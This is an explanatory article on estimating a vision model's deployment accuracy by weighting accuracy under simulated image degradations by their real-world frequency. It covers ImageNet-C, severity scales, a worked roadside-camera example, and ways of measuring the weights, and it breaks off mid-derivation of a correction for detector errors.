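# Estimating a vision model's accuracy in deployment from test images with simulated degradations

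## What a deployment-weighted accuracy estimate is

A deployment-weighted accuracy estimate is a forecast of a vision model's accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, on all the images its camera captures in deployment. Developers usually measure accuracy on test photographs that are mostly sharp and well lit. A deployed camera also captures images that are dark, blurred or shot through rain, and the model will probably do worse on those. To make the estimate, the tester alters copies of clean test images with algorithms that imitate darkness, blur or rain (simulated degradations), measures the model's accuracy on each set of copies, and averages the results, weighting each result by how often the camera will capture images of that kind.

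Distribution shift occurs when the images a model processes in use differ statistically from the ones its developers trained and tested it on. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a change in the images themselves (covariate shift) from a change in how often each label occurs and a change in which label belongs to which image. Fog is a case of covariate shift, since a cyclist in fog is still a cyclist. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying real shifts, contains a formulation that is more useful here, in which training and test data are mixtures of the same domains in different proportions. For example, a set of clear photographs has nearly all its weight on one domain, while images from a camera on an unlit road come from the same domains in other proportions. If the model's accuracy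 within each domain is known, its accuracy under a new mixture can be calculated as a weighted average.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The best-known set of simulated degradations is ImageNet-C. To make it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of degradation, which they call corruptions:

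- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they want to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar images.

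They condense the 75 results into one score. For a corruption type $c$, let $E_{s,c}$ be the model's error rate at severity $s$. The corruption error compares the model with AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the yardstick:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the unweighted average of the 15 values, usually given as a percentage. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images and an mCE of 76.7%, with single values between 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass. Averaged over the types, its error was therefore about three quarters of AlexNet's. Because the mCE is relative to AlexNet, it can't be converted directly into an accuracy. Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the types unequally, since an extra percentage point of error raises the mCE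 more on a type where AlexNet's error was low than on one where it was high. The mCE excludes clean images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich report the clean error separately.

What makes this odd is the definition a few pages earlier in the same paper. There Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

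the probability that the model $f$ gives the right label $y$ to a corrupted image $c(x)$, averaged over corruptions drawn at random. And they let the distribution of $c$ approximate the real-world frequency of the corruptions. Under that definition a common corruption counts for more than a rare one. In the mCE each type counts for one fifteenth wherever the camera stands, and the heaviest fog goes into the sum alongside the lightest with no regard to which is commoner. Frequency has a part only in the choice of the 15 types, which Hendrycks and Dietterich picked as ones "frequently encountered in natural images".

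Later work has mostly kept the plain average. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to video. They defined robustness over the real-world distribution of corruptions but estimated it with an unweighted mean over 12 types and five severities. They accounted for frequency only in choosing the corruptions, including fewer kinds of noise and blur and more kinds of weather and transmission faults. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) keeps the expectation but defines $C$ as the benchmark's list of 19 corruptions and robustness as the average accuracy across all of them.

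In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, which covers 53 studies, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) criticize the mCE and related metrics for treating all conditions as equally likely and equally important, even though natural phenomena differ widely in frequency and consequences. Their example is snow, which is improbable in Egypt or Florida, however much it matters elsewhere.

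Yi and colleagues assume that nobody knows in advance which problems a deployed model will face. This is true for a public ranking of models, because no single site's frequencies could supply the weights. A test of how well models generalise to unfamiliar images also hardly needs frequencies. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) take this approach further in *LAION-C*. They found that scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off, and that images much like its corruptions already occur in the huge web collections used to train current models, so a good score may only mean that the model has seen such images before. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of small pictures and overlaid stickers, which they chose partly because such images are rare even on the web.

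Almost all of this is reversed when the goal is to forecast the accuracy of one particular camera. The model can have been trained on images of rain, provided the camera will encounter rain in deployment and the test images aren't copies of training images. A mosaic distortion would have a weight of almost zero on any road. Because the site is known, the frequency of each degradation there can at least be measured.

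### Weighting by frequency of use

Software engineers faced the same difficulty decades earlier. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) define a program's operational profile as its inputs and their relative frequencies, and they advise testers to select test cases in proportion to those frequencies. The measured failure rate should then match the one users experience. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) gives a current definition of the profile as a probability distribution over the demands and operating conditions that occur in use, and warns that a test with a different profile can yield a biased estimate. The article is mainly about language models, but Zhao extends the argument to image classifiers. Two users of the same program can experience different failure rates because one of them more often encounters inputs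 on which it fails.

Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults, which favours hard and suspicious cases, from testing to decide whether a system is good enough for its intended use. Removing many faults can do little to improve reliability. In Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the recorded faults were of a kind that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. By Zhao's rough calculation, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. ImageNet-C is closer to a fault-finding test, but its results can help estimate accuracy in a particular use if someone supplies how often each corruption occurs there.

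The calculation is short. Divide the images that the camera will deliver into conditions, where a condition is one degradation at one severity, and "clean" is a condition like the others. The conditions must not overlap, so an image that is both dark and wet needs a condition of its own. For each condition $k$, the condition accuracy $a_k$ is the share of correct predictions under it, and the deployment weight $w_k$ is the share of deployment images that fall under it. If the conditions cover everything, the weights add up to one, and the deployment-weighted accuracy is

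$$A = \sum_k w_k\,a_k .$$

A deployment-weighted accuracy estimate takes the expectation of Hendrycks and Dietterich, restores the real frequency of each corruption, and includes clean images. The tester doesn't have to collect images in those proportions. She can test every condition on the same number of images and apply the weights afterwards, which is a simple case of importance weighting.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, compute the same sum for errors instead of correct classifications. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the misclassification rate in each, and add up the rates weighted by the operational profile. Their demonstration uses points in a square instead of photographs, with 250 × 250 cells. A test plan for a camera may have a dozen conditions, each much coarser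 than a cell, so inputs can vary much more within a condition.

The choice of weights can matter more than how carefully the test is run. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and two competent testers with 1,000 images each. The tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, and the one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Wiesbrock gives a ratio of about three dogs to four cats for Germany, which makes the accuracy there 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by reweighting the accuracies for cats and dogs. The same arithmetic applies when the weights belong to image conditions instead of classes of object.

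### One camera, two models

In an invented example, a town wants to mount a roadside camera that classifies road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and it has two models to choose from. A tester tests both models under four conditions. The town is considering two sites, one where the camera would work mostly by day and one where it would work mostly by night.

| Condition | Accuracy, model A | Accuracy, model B | Weight, day site | Weight, night site |
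|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Low light | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Motion blur | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Rain | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, model B scores higher, at 0.850 to 0.825. If the tester leaves out the clean images, as in the mCE, model B's lead grows, to 0.827 against 0.783.

At the day site, the weighted sum for model A is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.85 = 0.916. Model B's is 0.902, so the town should use model A there, even though model B has the higher plain average. At the night site, model B is ahead by 0.855 to 0.820. The models are the same at both sites, and the ranking changes because the mix of images does. Equal weights also assume a particular mix, in which a quarter of all images are dark, a quarter blurred and a quarter rainy.

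The ranking depends almost entirely on low light, where the two models' accuracies differ by 0.10. If blur and rain keep their day-site weights and images shift from clean to low light, the models' estimated accuracies become equal when about 19% of images are dark. The town should prefer A below that share and B above it. It therefore only needs to know whether the share is above or below 19%, which a rough count would show at either of these two sites.

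The example also gives some support to the concern of Drenkow and colleagues that a good average can hide failure in rare but important conditions. If model A got every low-light image at the day site wrong, its deployment-weighted accuracy would still be 0.860. Weighting by frequency addresses the part of their objection to the mCE about how often conditions occur, but not the part about consequences, because a pedestrian missed in the dark still counts the same as any other error. A tester could weight each kind of error by the harm it causes, but the result would be an expected harm, not an accuracy. It seems cleaner to keep the weights as frequencies and report the accuracy for each condition next to the total.

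### Four sources of error

The figures above are exact only because they are invented. In a real test, every quantity in the sum is an estimate or a stand-in, and the result can differ from the true deployment accuracy for four reasons.

1. **Sampling.** The tester measures each condition accuracy on a limited number of images.
2. **Wrong weights.** The shares she assigns to the conditions differ from the real ones at the site.
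3. **Simulation.** The model's accuracy on simulated rain differs from its accuracy on real rain.
4. **Uncovered conditions.** Some images, say those taken through a cracked lens, belong to no condition in the test.

To write the total error as a sum, the notation has to separate what the tester has from what she would like to have. Let $\hat a_k$ be the accuracy she measures under condition $k$, $a_k$ the accuracy she would find with an unlimited supply of simulated images, and $r_k$ the accuracy on real images of that condition at the site. Her estimated weights $\hat w_k$ add up to one. The true weights $w_k$ add up to $1-u$, where $u$ is the uncovered share, the share of deployment images that no condition represents. Dividing by $1-u$ gives $v_k = w_k/(1-u)$, the true share of condition $k$ among the covered images. Finally, let $R = \sum_k v_k r_k$ be the real accuracy on all covered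 images together and $r_u$ the accuracy on the uncovered ones. The true deployment accuracy is then $A = (1-u)R + u\,r_u$, the estimate is $\hat A = \sum_k \hat w_k \hat a_k$, and the difference splits exactly into four parts:

$$\hat A - A = \underbrace{\sum_k \hat w_k(\hat a_k - a_k)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (\hat w_k - v_k)\,a_k}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_k v_k(a_k - r_k)}_{\text{simulation}} + \underbrace{u\,(R - r_u)}_{\text{uncovered}}$$

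More test images reduce only the first of the four terms. The second term can be large. For example, a tester who applied the day-site weights to the night site would overestimate model A's accuracy by 0.096 and choose the wrong model. The third term depends on what the images show as well as on how realistic the simulated degradations are. If cyclists are rarer at three in the morning than in the test set, the accuracy on real dark images will differ from $a_k$ even when the simulated darkness is perfect.

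The error terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose the tester at the night site puts 0.05 too much weight on clean images and 0.05 too little on dark ones, which raises model A's estimate by 0.0125. Suppose her simulated darkness is also harsher than real darkness and lowers the model's accuracy on dark images by an extra 0.028. At a weight of 0.45, this lowers the estimate by 0.0126. Her estimate would then agree with the field accuracy to three decimal places, even though both her weights and her accuracy on dark images were wrong.

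## Choosing the degradations and their severity levels

The town's tester has to work out the conditions herself. She starts with a description of the deployment: where the camera stands, what hours it runs, what lens and sensor it has, and how its images reach the model. From this she lists everything that could degrade an image and crosses out what can't matter. For each remaining degradation, she chooses a unit of severity and divides the range of severity into conditions.

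### Following the image from the street to the model

To avoid forgetting something, she can follow the image along its path. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) classify each degradation by the stage of the imaging pipeline at which it mainly arises and by its main visible effect. They use four stages and eleven effects, such as noise, blur and obstruction, and combine them into twelve groups. For the roadside camera, a list by stage might look like this:

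| Stage | Typical degradations | At the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fog, rain, snow, frost, dirt or droplets on the lens | Rain, fog, spray from lorries, nightfall |
| Sensor and optics | Noise, defocus, motion blur, defective pixels | Noise at night, smeared vehicles, a lens knocked out of focus |
| Image processing | Wrong exposure or colour, lost contrast, low resolution, compression | Burnt-out headlights, heavy compression |
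| Transfer | Missing data, memory and timing faults | Blocks missing after a network fault |

Becker and colleagues put faults that exist only over time, such as flickering light or an autofocus that keeps hunting, in a separate group. They also admit that assigning a mixed case to one stage is a convention. Nightfall is a mixed case because it darkens the street, but the camera's exposure control determines much of how the image looks.

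The tester needs to list the imaging stages where degradations arise as well as their visible effects, because different causes can produce the same effect. For example, defocus, motion and the camera's noise-smoothing can all make an image look blurred. Defocus lasts until someone adjusts the lens. Motion blur depends on speed and exposure time, so it's more common at night, and smoothing depends on the camera's software. A single weight for "blur" would combine three things that occur at different rates. The model may also react differently to them. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that handles a benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail under motion blur.

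The full list of degradations is usually too long to test. Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 23 degradations on 26 crowd-counting models in their benchmark *CrowdCC* and found very unequal effects. Blurring the distant part of the scene nearly doubled the average counting error, while cast shadows raised it by 11.5%. This ranking holds only for the severities they chose. How often a degradation occurs also matters as much as how far it lowers accuracy. If the tester treats the images of condition $k$ as clean, her estimate changes by $w_k(a_{\text{clean}} - a_k)$. At the night site, treating low-light images as clean would raise model A's estimate by 0.11, and doing the same for rain would raise it by 0.01. If she is sure that network faults spoil fewer than one image in 500, she can leave them out, because they can't change the accuracy by more than 0.002 however badly the model handles them.

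In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues use a language model to choose the degradations. Their tool, DeepBench, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the domain and a list of 16 image operations, and prompts it to say which are useful in that domain and why. To validate the choices, they ran the prompt ten times for each of six domains, kept the operations that a majority of runs selected, and compared these with their own short lists of operations that should always or never appear. For example, rain had to appear for driving and must not appear for medical images. The selections satisfied all of these rules.

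That is a weak test. The rules cover only obvious cases, and repeating a prompt with the model's randomness turned down mostly shows that the answer is stable. Koddenbrock and colleagues didn't compare the selections with images from the field. They also asked for data augmentations, which are changes to training images that help a model learn more from them, rather than for the degradations a camera will produce. GPT-4o recommended mirroring faces because it makes a dataset more diverse, but a roadside camera doesn't mirror its images. The list of 16 contains neither fog nor compression, so no answer could have included them. A language model seems useful for suggesting degradations that the tester has overlooked, provided she checks them against the pipeline and doesn't restrict the model to a fixed list.

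### Why "severity 3" has no frequency

Weighting a condition requires a way to decide which deployment images belong to it. The label "fog at severity 3" doesn't provide one. The severity number is an index into a list of settings that the benchmark's designers picked, such as the width of a blur or the variance of the noise, and isn't something weather stations record.

Becker and colleagues measured what these levels do to photographs from COCO, a large labelled collection. They compared each degraded image with its clean original using three measures:

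- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is based on the mean squared difference between pixels (MSE). It equals $10\log_{10}(\text{MAX}^2/\text{MSE})$ decibels, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and a lower figure means a stronger degradation.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. It is 1 for identical images, so Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM.
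- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, is the distance between the two images in the internal features of a neural network. It is 0 for identical images and grows with the difference.

These are some of their PSNR values, in decibels. The second kind of Gaussian blur comes from ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality.

| Degradation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
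|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (ImageNet-C) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian blur (ImageNet-C) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur (ARNIQA) | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Colour saturation (ImageNet-C) | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet-C) | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |

The two blurs share a name and a five-level scale, but level 3 of ARNIQA's is about as strong as level 1 of ImageNet-C's. LPIPS agrees, with 0.161 and 0.171. ARNIQA's level 1 leaves the image practically unchanged. The steps within a scale are uneven too: ImageNet-C's blur loses 3.3 decibels between levels 1 and 2 but only 0.9 between levels 3 and 4. For colour saturation the order itself breaks down, since level 3 changes the image less than level 2 does. (The SSIM values appear to be on different scales in different tables. At level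 5 the two blurs are close in PSNR and LPIPS, yet 1 − SSIM is 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other, so it's safer to leave SSIM out of comparisons between benchmarks.)

The level number is also a poor guide to accuracy. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, starts to drop visibly at level 3 under Gaussian noise but only at level 4 under shot noise. It leaves out level 5 because the degradation often hides the object, but the town's tester has to include hard images that the camera will deliver.

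Equal weights for the five levels therefore imply a different mix of strengths for each degradation.

### Physical units

The simplest remedy is to state severity in a unit that someone can measure at the site. For darkness this can be the stop, which is a halving of the light, so a scene three stops darker sends the camera an eighth of the light. To simulate this properly, the tester has to scale the light at the sensor rather than the pixel values in a finished JPEG, which aren't proportional to light. She also has to imitate the camera's response. At dusk a camera lengthens the exposure and amplifies the signal, so the image may look bright enough but noisy and smeared.

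For fog the natural unit is optical depth. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard model

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A_{\text{air}}\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $A_{\text{air}}$ is the light scattered by the atmosphere, $d(x)$ is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. The product $\beta d$ is the optical depth, and $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which a beam has fallen to 5% of its strength, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 300 metres, 74% of the light from a cyclist 30 metres away reaches the camera, but only 22% of the light from a car at 150 metres.

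ImageNet-C's fog and blur ignore how far objects are from the camera. Kar and colleagues designed 20 degradations, most of which use the depth of the scene or a full 3D model of it. Their fog thickens with distance, and their motion blur smears near objects more than far ones. For images without depth data, they estimate the depth with another neural network, MiDaS. A model's errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth. They also compared their focus effects with those of Adobe After Effects, a commercial tool, and found a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. Both checks compare one simulation with another, and the model tested estimated the orientation of surfaces, so these checks don't establish how well a classifier's accuracy would carry over to real fog.

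Because the roadside camera doesn't move, the tester can measure the distances along the road once and use them for every test image taken from that position. For photographs from elsewhere, she would need estimated depth. MiDaS estimates only relative depth, so she would have to set the scale in metres from objects at known distances for $\beta$ to be meaningful.

Not every degradation has a convenient unit. Hasan and Peng set low light by an exposure multiplier and video compression by the encoder's quality setting, but for rain and snow they matched the contrast, brightness and colour of real bad-weather photographs. They say that their three levels are ordered within a degradation but not comparable between degradations. *AegisBench* (2026), a test for search-and-rescue drones, also uses physical units where it can, though its levels aren't fitted to real incidents. Comparability between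 degradations matters less for a weighted estimate than for a benchmark. The sum can include rain in millimetres per hour and darkness in stops, because each has its own weight and measured accuracy.

### Measured image change and continuous severity

Where no physical unit exists, the tester can define severity by how much the image changes. Becker and colleagues' software measures the strength of each native level, sets reference strengths on that scale, and picks the native level nearest to the one requested. Kar and colleagues similarly tuned their motion blur and other effects to the same average SSIM as the corresponding ImageNet-C level, so their levels have the same uneven steps as ImageNet-C's.

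Measuring severity by how much an image changes makes benchmarks easier to compare, but different measures can rank the same degradations differently. JPEG compression at level 5 is milder than Gaussian noise at level 1 by PSNR (24.4 against 22.3 decibels) but stronger by LPIPS (0.416 against 0.329). Becker and colleagues therefore use the measures to describe images, not to predict how hard they are for a model. The greater difficulty for weighting is that all three measures need the clean original. A photograph of a foggy street has no fog-free version taken at the same instant, so nobody can count how many field images have an LPIPS of 0.4. Some measures need no original, but a tester who uses one has to apply it to both her simulated and her field images.

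Instead of repairing the levels, one can do away with them. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measure accuracy over the whole range from an intact image to one with no visible information left. Their scale is $\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$, cut off at zero. VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the information that a person could extract from the original is still available in the degraded copy. For each degradation, the test runs as follows:

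1. Draw an image and a random setting of the degradation, apply it, and compute $\Delta_v$.
2. Put the result in one of 40 equal bins between 0 and 1, and record whether the model was right.
3. After many draws, compute the accuracy in each bin that has enough images.
4. Fit a smooth curve that can only fall as $\Delta_v$ rises, starting from the accuracy on clean images.
5. Take the area under the curve as the robustness score.

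With 50,000 images per degradation, Shen and colleagues covered between 59% and 100% of the $\Delta_v$ range for the nine degradations they share with ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C has five times as many images of each type, but its images cover only 33% to 59% of the range. Its Gaussian noise set has almost no images with $\Delta_v$ below 0.5, which affects how models rank. Two models with nearly the same accuracy on that set differed over the full range, and another pair reversed in rank.

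They also showed degraded images to 7,718 people. No model of the time matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. Under heavy Gaussian noise, however, the best three models did better than people. People found the various kinds of noise about equally hard. Models did about equally well under weak Gaussian and weak uniform noise, but they did better under uniform noise than Gaussian noise once $\Delta_v$ passed 0.8. A tester therefore shouldn't merge two conditions just because they look alike to her.

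The area under the curve weights every value of $\Delta_v$ equally, which is no more realistic for a road than weighting five levels equally. Shen and colleagues note that an application could use another distribution, such as one that favours heavy snow for a model in the Arctic. If $p(s)$ is the distribution of severity at the site and $a(s)$ is the accuracy curve, the weighted version is $\int a(s)\,p(s)\,ds$. The distribution is hard to obtain on their scale because VIF also needs a clean original. The tester can still draw random settings and fit a falling curve as they do, but with stops or optical depth on the horizontal axis instead of $\Delta_v$.

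### How finely to cut severity

A tester who prefers a short table of conditions has to decide how wide a range of severity each condition may cover. Suppose that model A's accuracy $s$ stops below normal light is $a(s) = 0.95 - 0.03s^2$, and that the dark images at the night site are spread evenly between 0 and 5 stops. Their average accuracy is then 0.70, as in the example. If the tester simulates only the midpoint of this range, she measures $a(2.5) = 0.7625$. This is too high because accuracy falls faster as the images get darker, so the darkest images lose more accuracy relative to the midpoint than the lightest ones gain.

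With a weight of 0.45, this raises model A's estimate at the night site from 0.820 to 0.848. Model B's accuracy falls less steeply, say as $0.92 - 0.0144s^2$, so its estimate rises only from 0.855 to 0.869. The shortcut inflates both estimates and shrinks B's lead from 0.035 to 0.020.

For images spread evenly over a bin of width $h$ and tested at its midpoint, the error is approximately

$$a(\text{midpoint}) - \bar a \approx -\frac{a''h^2}{24},$$

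where $\bar a$ is the true average in the bin and $a''$ is the curvature, which is negative where the curve bends downwards. Halving the width divides the error by four. For model A, one bin gives an error of 0.0625, two bins 0.0156, and five bins of one stop each 0.0025. Where accuracy has already collapsed and the curve levels out, the curvature is positive and a coarse bin underestimates the accuracy.

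The images in a bin are rarely spread evenly, and this can matter more than the curvature. If the day site's dark images come from dusk and lie between 0 and 2 stops, model A's average accuracy on them is 0.91 instead of 0.70, and its estimated accuracy at that site rises from 0.916 to 0.933. Using the same low-light accuracy at both sites assumes that their dark images are equally dark.

The tester can avoid the binning error entirely by giving every test image its own severity, drawn at random from the site's distribution within the bin. This requires knowing that distribution at least roughly. Otherwise she has to use narrower bins, each of which needs its own weight and enough test images. She can find out which bins to split with a small trial. She measures accuracy at both ends of a bin and in the middle, subtracts the average of the two ends from the middle value, and divides by three.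 The result approximates the error of a midpoint test when images are spread evenly across the bin. For model A in low light, it is (0.7625 − 0.575)/3 = 0.0625. Multiplied by the weight of the condition, the error is 0.028 at the night site, so she should split the bin there. If the day site's dark images covered the same five stops, the weighted error there would be only 0.005, and a single bin would probably be enough.

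## Measuring how often each condition occurs

Each condition in the tester's plan needs a deployment weight. She can estimate the weights from the camera's settings, from weather and daylight records, from a sample of images that people have labelled, or from software that labels every image. If the camera hasn't been installed yet, she may have to ask someone who knows the road. A public collection of road images can't replace these sources because, as Zhao points out, such a dataset is only a proxy until someone establishes how it relates to the intended use.

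### What to count

The share of hours that are dark can differ a lot from the share of images that are dark. Car makers choose between similar measures under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, when they grade exposure, which is how often a vehicle is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous. The consultancy Kugler Maag recommends counting occurrences for faults that matter only when something else happens, such as an airbag that fails in a collision, and measuring duration for faults with an immediate effect, such as headlights going out at night. The standard also has tables of typical situations, but according to *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014), they can make exposure values too high.

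Suppose the camera at the day site runs for ten hours a day, two of them dark, and takes pictures whenever something passes. It takes 115 images an hour in daylight and 40 in the dark. On average, an image shows two road users in daylight and one in the dark. Each passage produces five images in slow daytime traffic and two in the dark.

| Unit | Dark | Total | Low-light share |
|---|---|---|---|
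| Hour | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Image | 80 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Road user in an image | 80 | 1,920 | 4.2% |
| Decision (one per passage) | 40 | 224 | 17.9% |

Model B is the better choice for the town when the low-light share is above 19%, so a tester who counted hours would pick the wrong model. The town's models label one image at a time, so the image is the right unit to count. If the software instead combined all the images of a passage into one decision, the tester would have to count decisions. She would also have to measure accuracy per decision, because a vote over five images can be right when two of the labels are wrong.

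### Camera settings, weather records and hand labels

Many cameras store the exposure time and the gain (how far the camera amplifies the signal) with each image. If the aperture is fixed and the camera adjusts these settings to keep image brightness constant, they show how dark the street was. A camera that goes from 1/1000 of a second at gain 1 to 1/125 at gain 4 is collecting light for eight times as long and amplifying the signal four times as much, so the scene is 32 times, or five stops, darker. Once both settings reach their limits, they stop changing even if the street gets darker. Headlights can also cause the camera to set its exposure for a bright street when the street is dark.

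Exposure time also helps estimate how often motion blur occurs. A car at 50 km/h moves 11 centimetres in 1/125 of a second and 56 centimetres in 1/25. But the camera settings don't show whether the street is wet or the lens is dirty.

The nearest weather station is the obvious source of data on rain and fog, and its records may go back many years. But the station may be kilometres away, fog can fill one valley and miss the next, and an hourly total doesn't show whether the rain fell in ten minutes or sixty. The tester also has to match the records to the times of the images. If it rains in 10% of hours, and traffic and the number of images both fall by a third in those hours, only 6.9% of the images are rainy. Daylight is easier because the tester can calculate sunrise and sunset for any date and place, though street lamps and heavy cloud also affect how dark the images are.

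Labelling a random sample of field images by hand comes closest to measuring the weights directly. With 400 independent images and a true low-light share of 8%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Pictures taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so the sample should be spread over many days. The labellers' definition of each condition should match the test. If the simulated rain starts at a moderate shower, for example, they shouldn't count drizzle as rain. Comparing field images with simulated ones from the edges of each condition helps them apply the definitions. They should record every condition present in each image, since separate counts of dark and rainy images don't show how many are both.

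Hand labelling often misses rare conditions. If fog appears in one image in 500, a sample of 400 will probably contain at most one foggy image.

### Estimating degradations from the images

Software can label far more images than people can. *ClearVision* (2025) describes weather classifiers for fixed traffic cameras in Ames, Iowa, which is close to what the town needs. The classifiers sort images into no precipitation, rain and snow, so they have to put a foggy image in one of those three classes. Prompting a general vision-language model is more flexible. *RealRestorer* (2026), a study of image restoration, includes a prompt for scoring any named degradation from 5 (none) to 1 (extreme) without a clean original. The score depends partly on how much of the image the degradation covers, with 20–50% of the area for a 3 and over 80% for a 1. This scale is a poor fit for darkness, because even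 slight darkness covers the whole image.

Man, Ohayon and colleagues (2025), in *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration*, went further and estimated the settings of the degradations themselves. They work on restoring old or poor photographs of faces, where researchers usually assume that a clean image $x$ became the degraded image $y$ like this:

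$$y = \text{JPEG}_Q\big((K * x)\downarrow_S + N\big)$$

The image is blurred by a kernel $K$, shrunk by a factor $S$, covered in random noise $N$ and compressed at JPEG quality $Q$. Four numbers describe the whole chain: blur width, shrinking factor, noise strength and quality. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They degraded clean faces with settings drawn evenly from wide ranges and trained a network to predict the four numbers from the degraded image. The training penalised wrong numbers, and it also penalised predictions that would produce a visibly different image.
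2. They ran the network on three sets of real photographs, LFW, WebPhoto and WIDER.
3. For each set they fitted a smooth density to the predictions with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every predicted value and adds the bumps up.
4. They drew new settings from that density and applied them to clean faces from another collection, CelebA. The result was three synthetic sets meant to resemble the real ones.

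The third step gives the kind of severity distribution that a deployment-weighted estimate needs. Earlier researchers had considered LFW the easiest of the three sets, and its images were indeed less blurred and less shrunken in the estimates, but unexpectedly they also appeared to be more heavily compressed.

Using a realistic distribution changed which restoration method looked best. The team's method, ELAD, had the lowest mean squared error of eight methods on images with evenly drawn settings, but came fifth on the LFW-like images.

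Man and colleagues tested the network on synthetic images, where they knew the true settings, and judged its predictions highly accurate. Another of their measures, the mean squared difference between the original input and the restored face after it is degraded again, gives an idea of the size of the error. On the LFW-like images, using predicted settings instead of true ones raised this figure by about 2.5 to 4.5 for each of the eight methods. It rose from 10.5 to 14.6 for the best method and from 92.4 to 95.8 for the worst, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

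Nobody knows the true settings of the real photographs, so the distributions that matter most couldn't be tested this way. Man and colleagues compared their synthetic sets with the real ones only by eye. They admit that some WebPhoto images seem to contain haze, which their four numbers can't express, and that different degradations can produce the same image. The predicted settings are probably also less spread out than the true ones, because a network trained on squared error tends to predict the average of all the settings that could have produced an image. A tester who used these predictions as weights would then put too few images in the mildest and harshest conditions. The study is about restoration, so it provides no evidence on whether a classifier's accuracy on the resampled images would match its accuracy on the real ones.

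The share of each degradation can also be estimated without making estimates for single images. *Crafting Training Degradation Distribution for the Accuracy-Generalization Trade-off in Real-World Super-Resolution* (2023) divides degradations into 75 bins and adjusts the share of each bin until the synthetic images, as a group, resemble 100 reference images. It measures resemblance with the Fréchet distance, which compares statistics of two sets of images. Shares estimated this way have a similar weakness when used as weights, since two different mixtures could match the reference images about equally well.

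### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Suppose the tester runs a low-light detector on the day site's images and it flags 11.8% of them. That isn't yet the low-light share, because the detector misses some dark images and flags some light ones. Let $q$ be the flagged share and $w$ the true share. Let TPR be the detector's sensitivity, the share of dark images that it flags, and FPR its false-positive rate, the share of other images that it flags. The flagged images consist of dark ones that the detector caught and others that it flagged by mistake:

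$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot w + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-w)$$

Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} .$$

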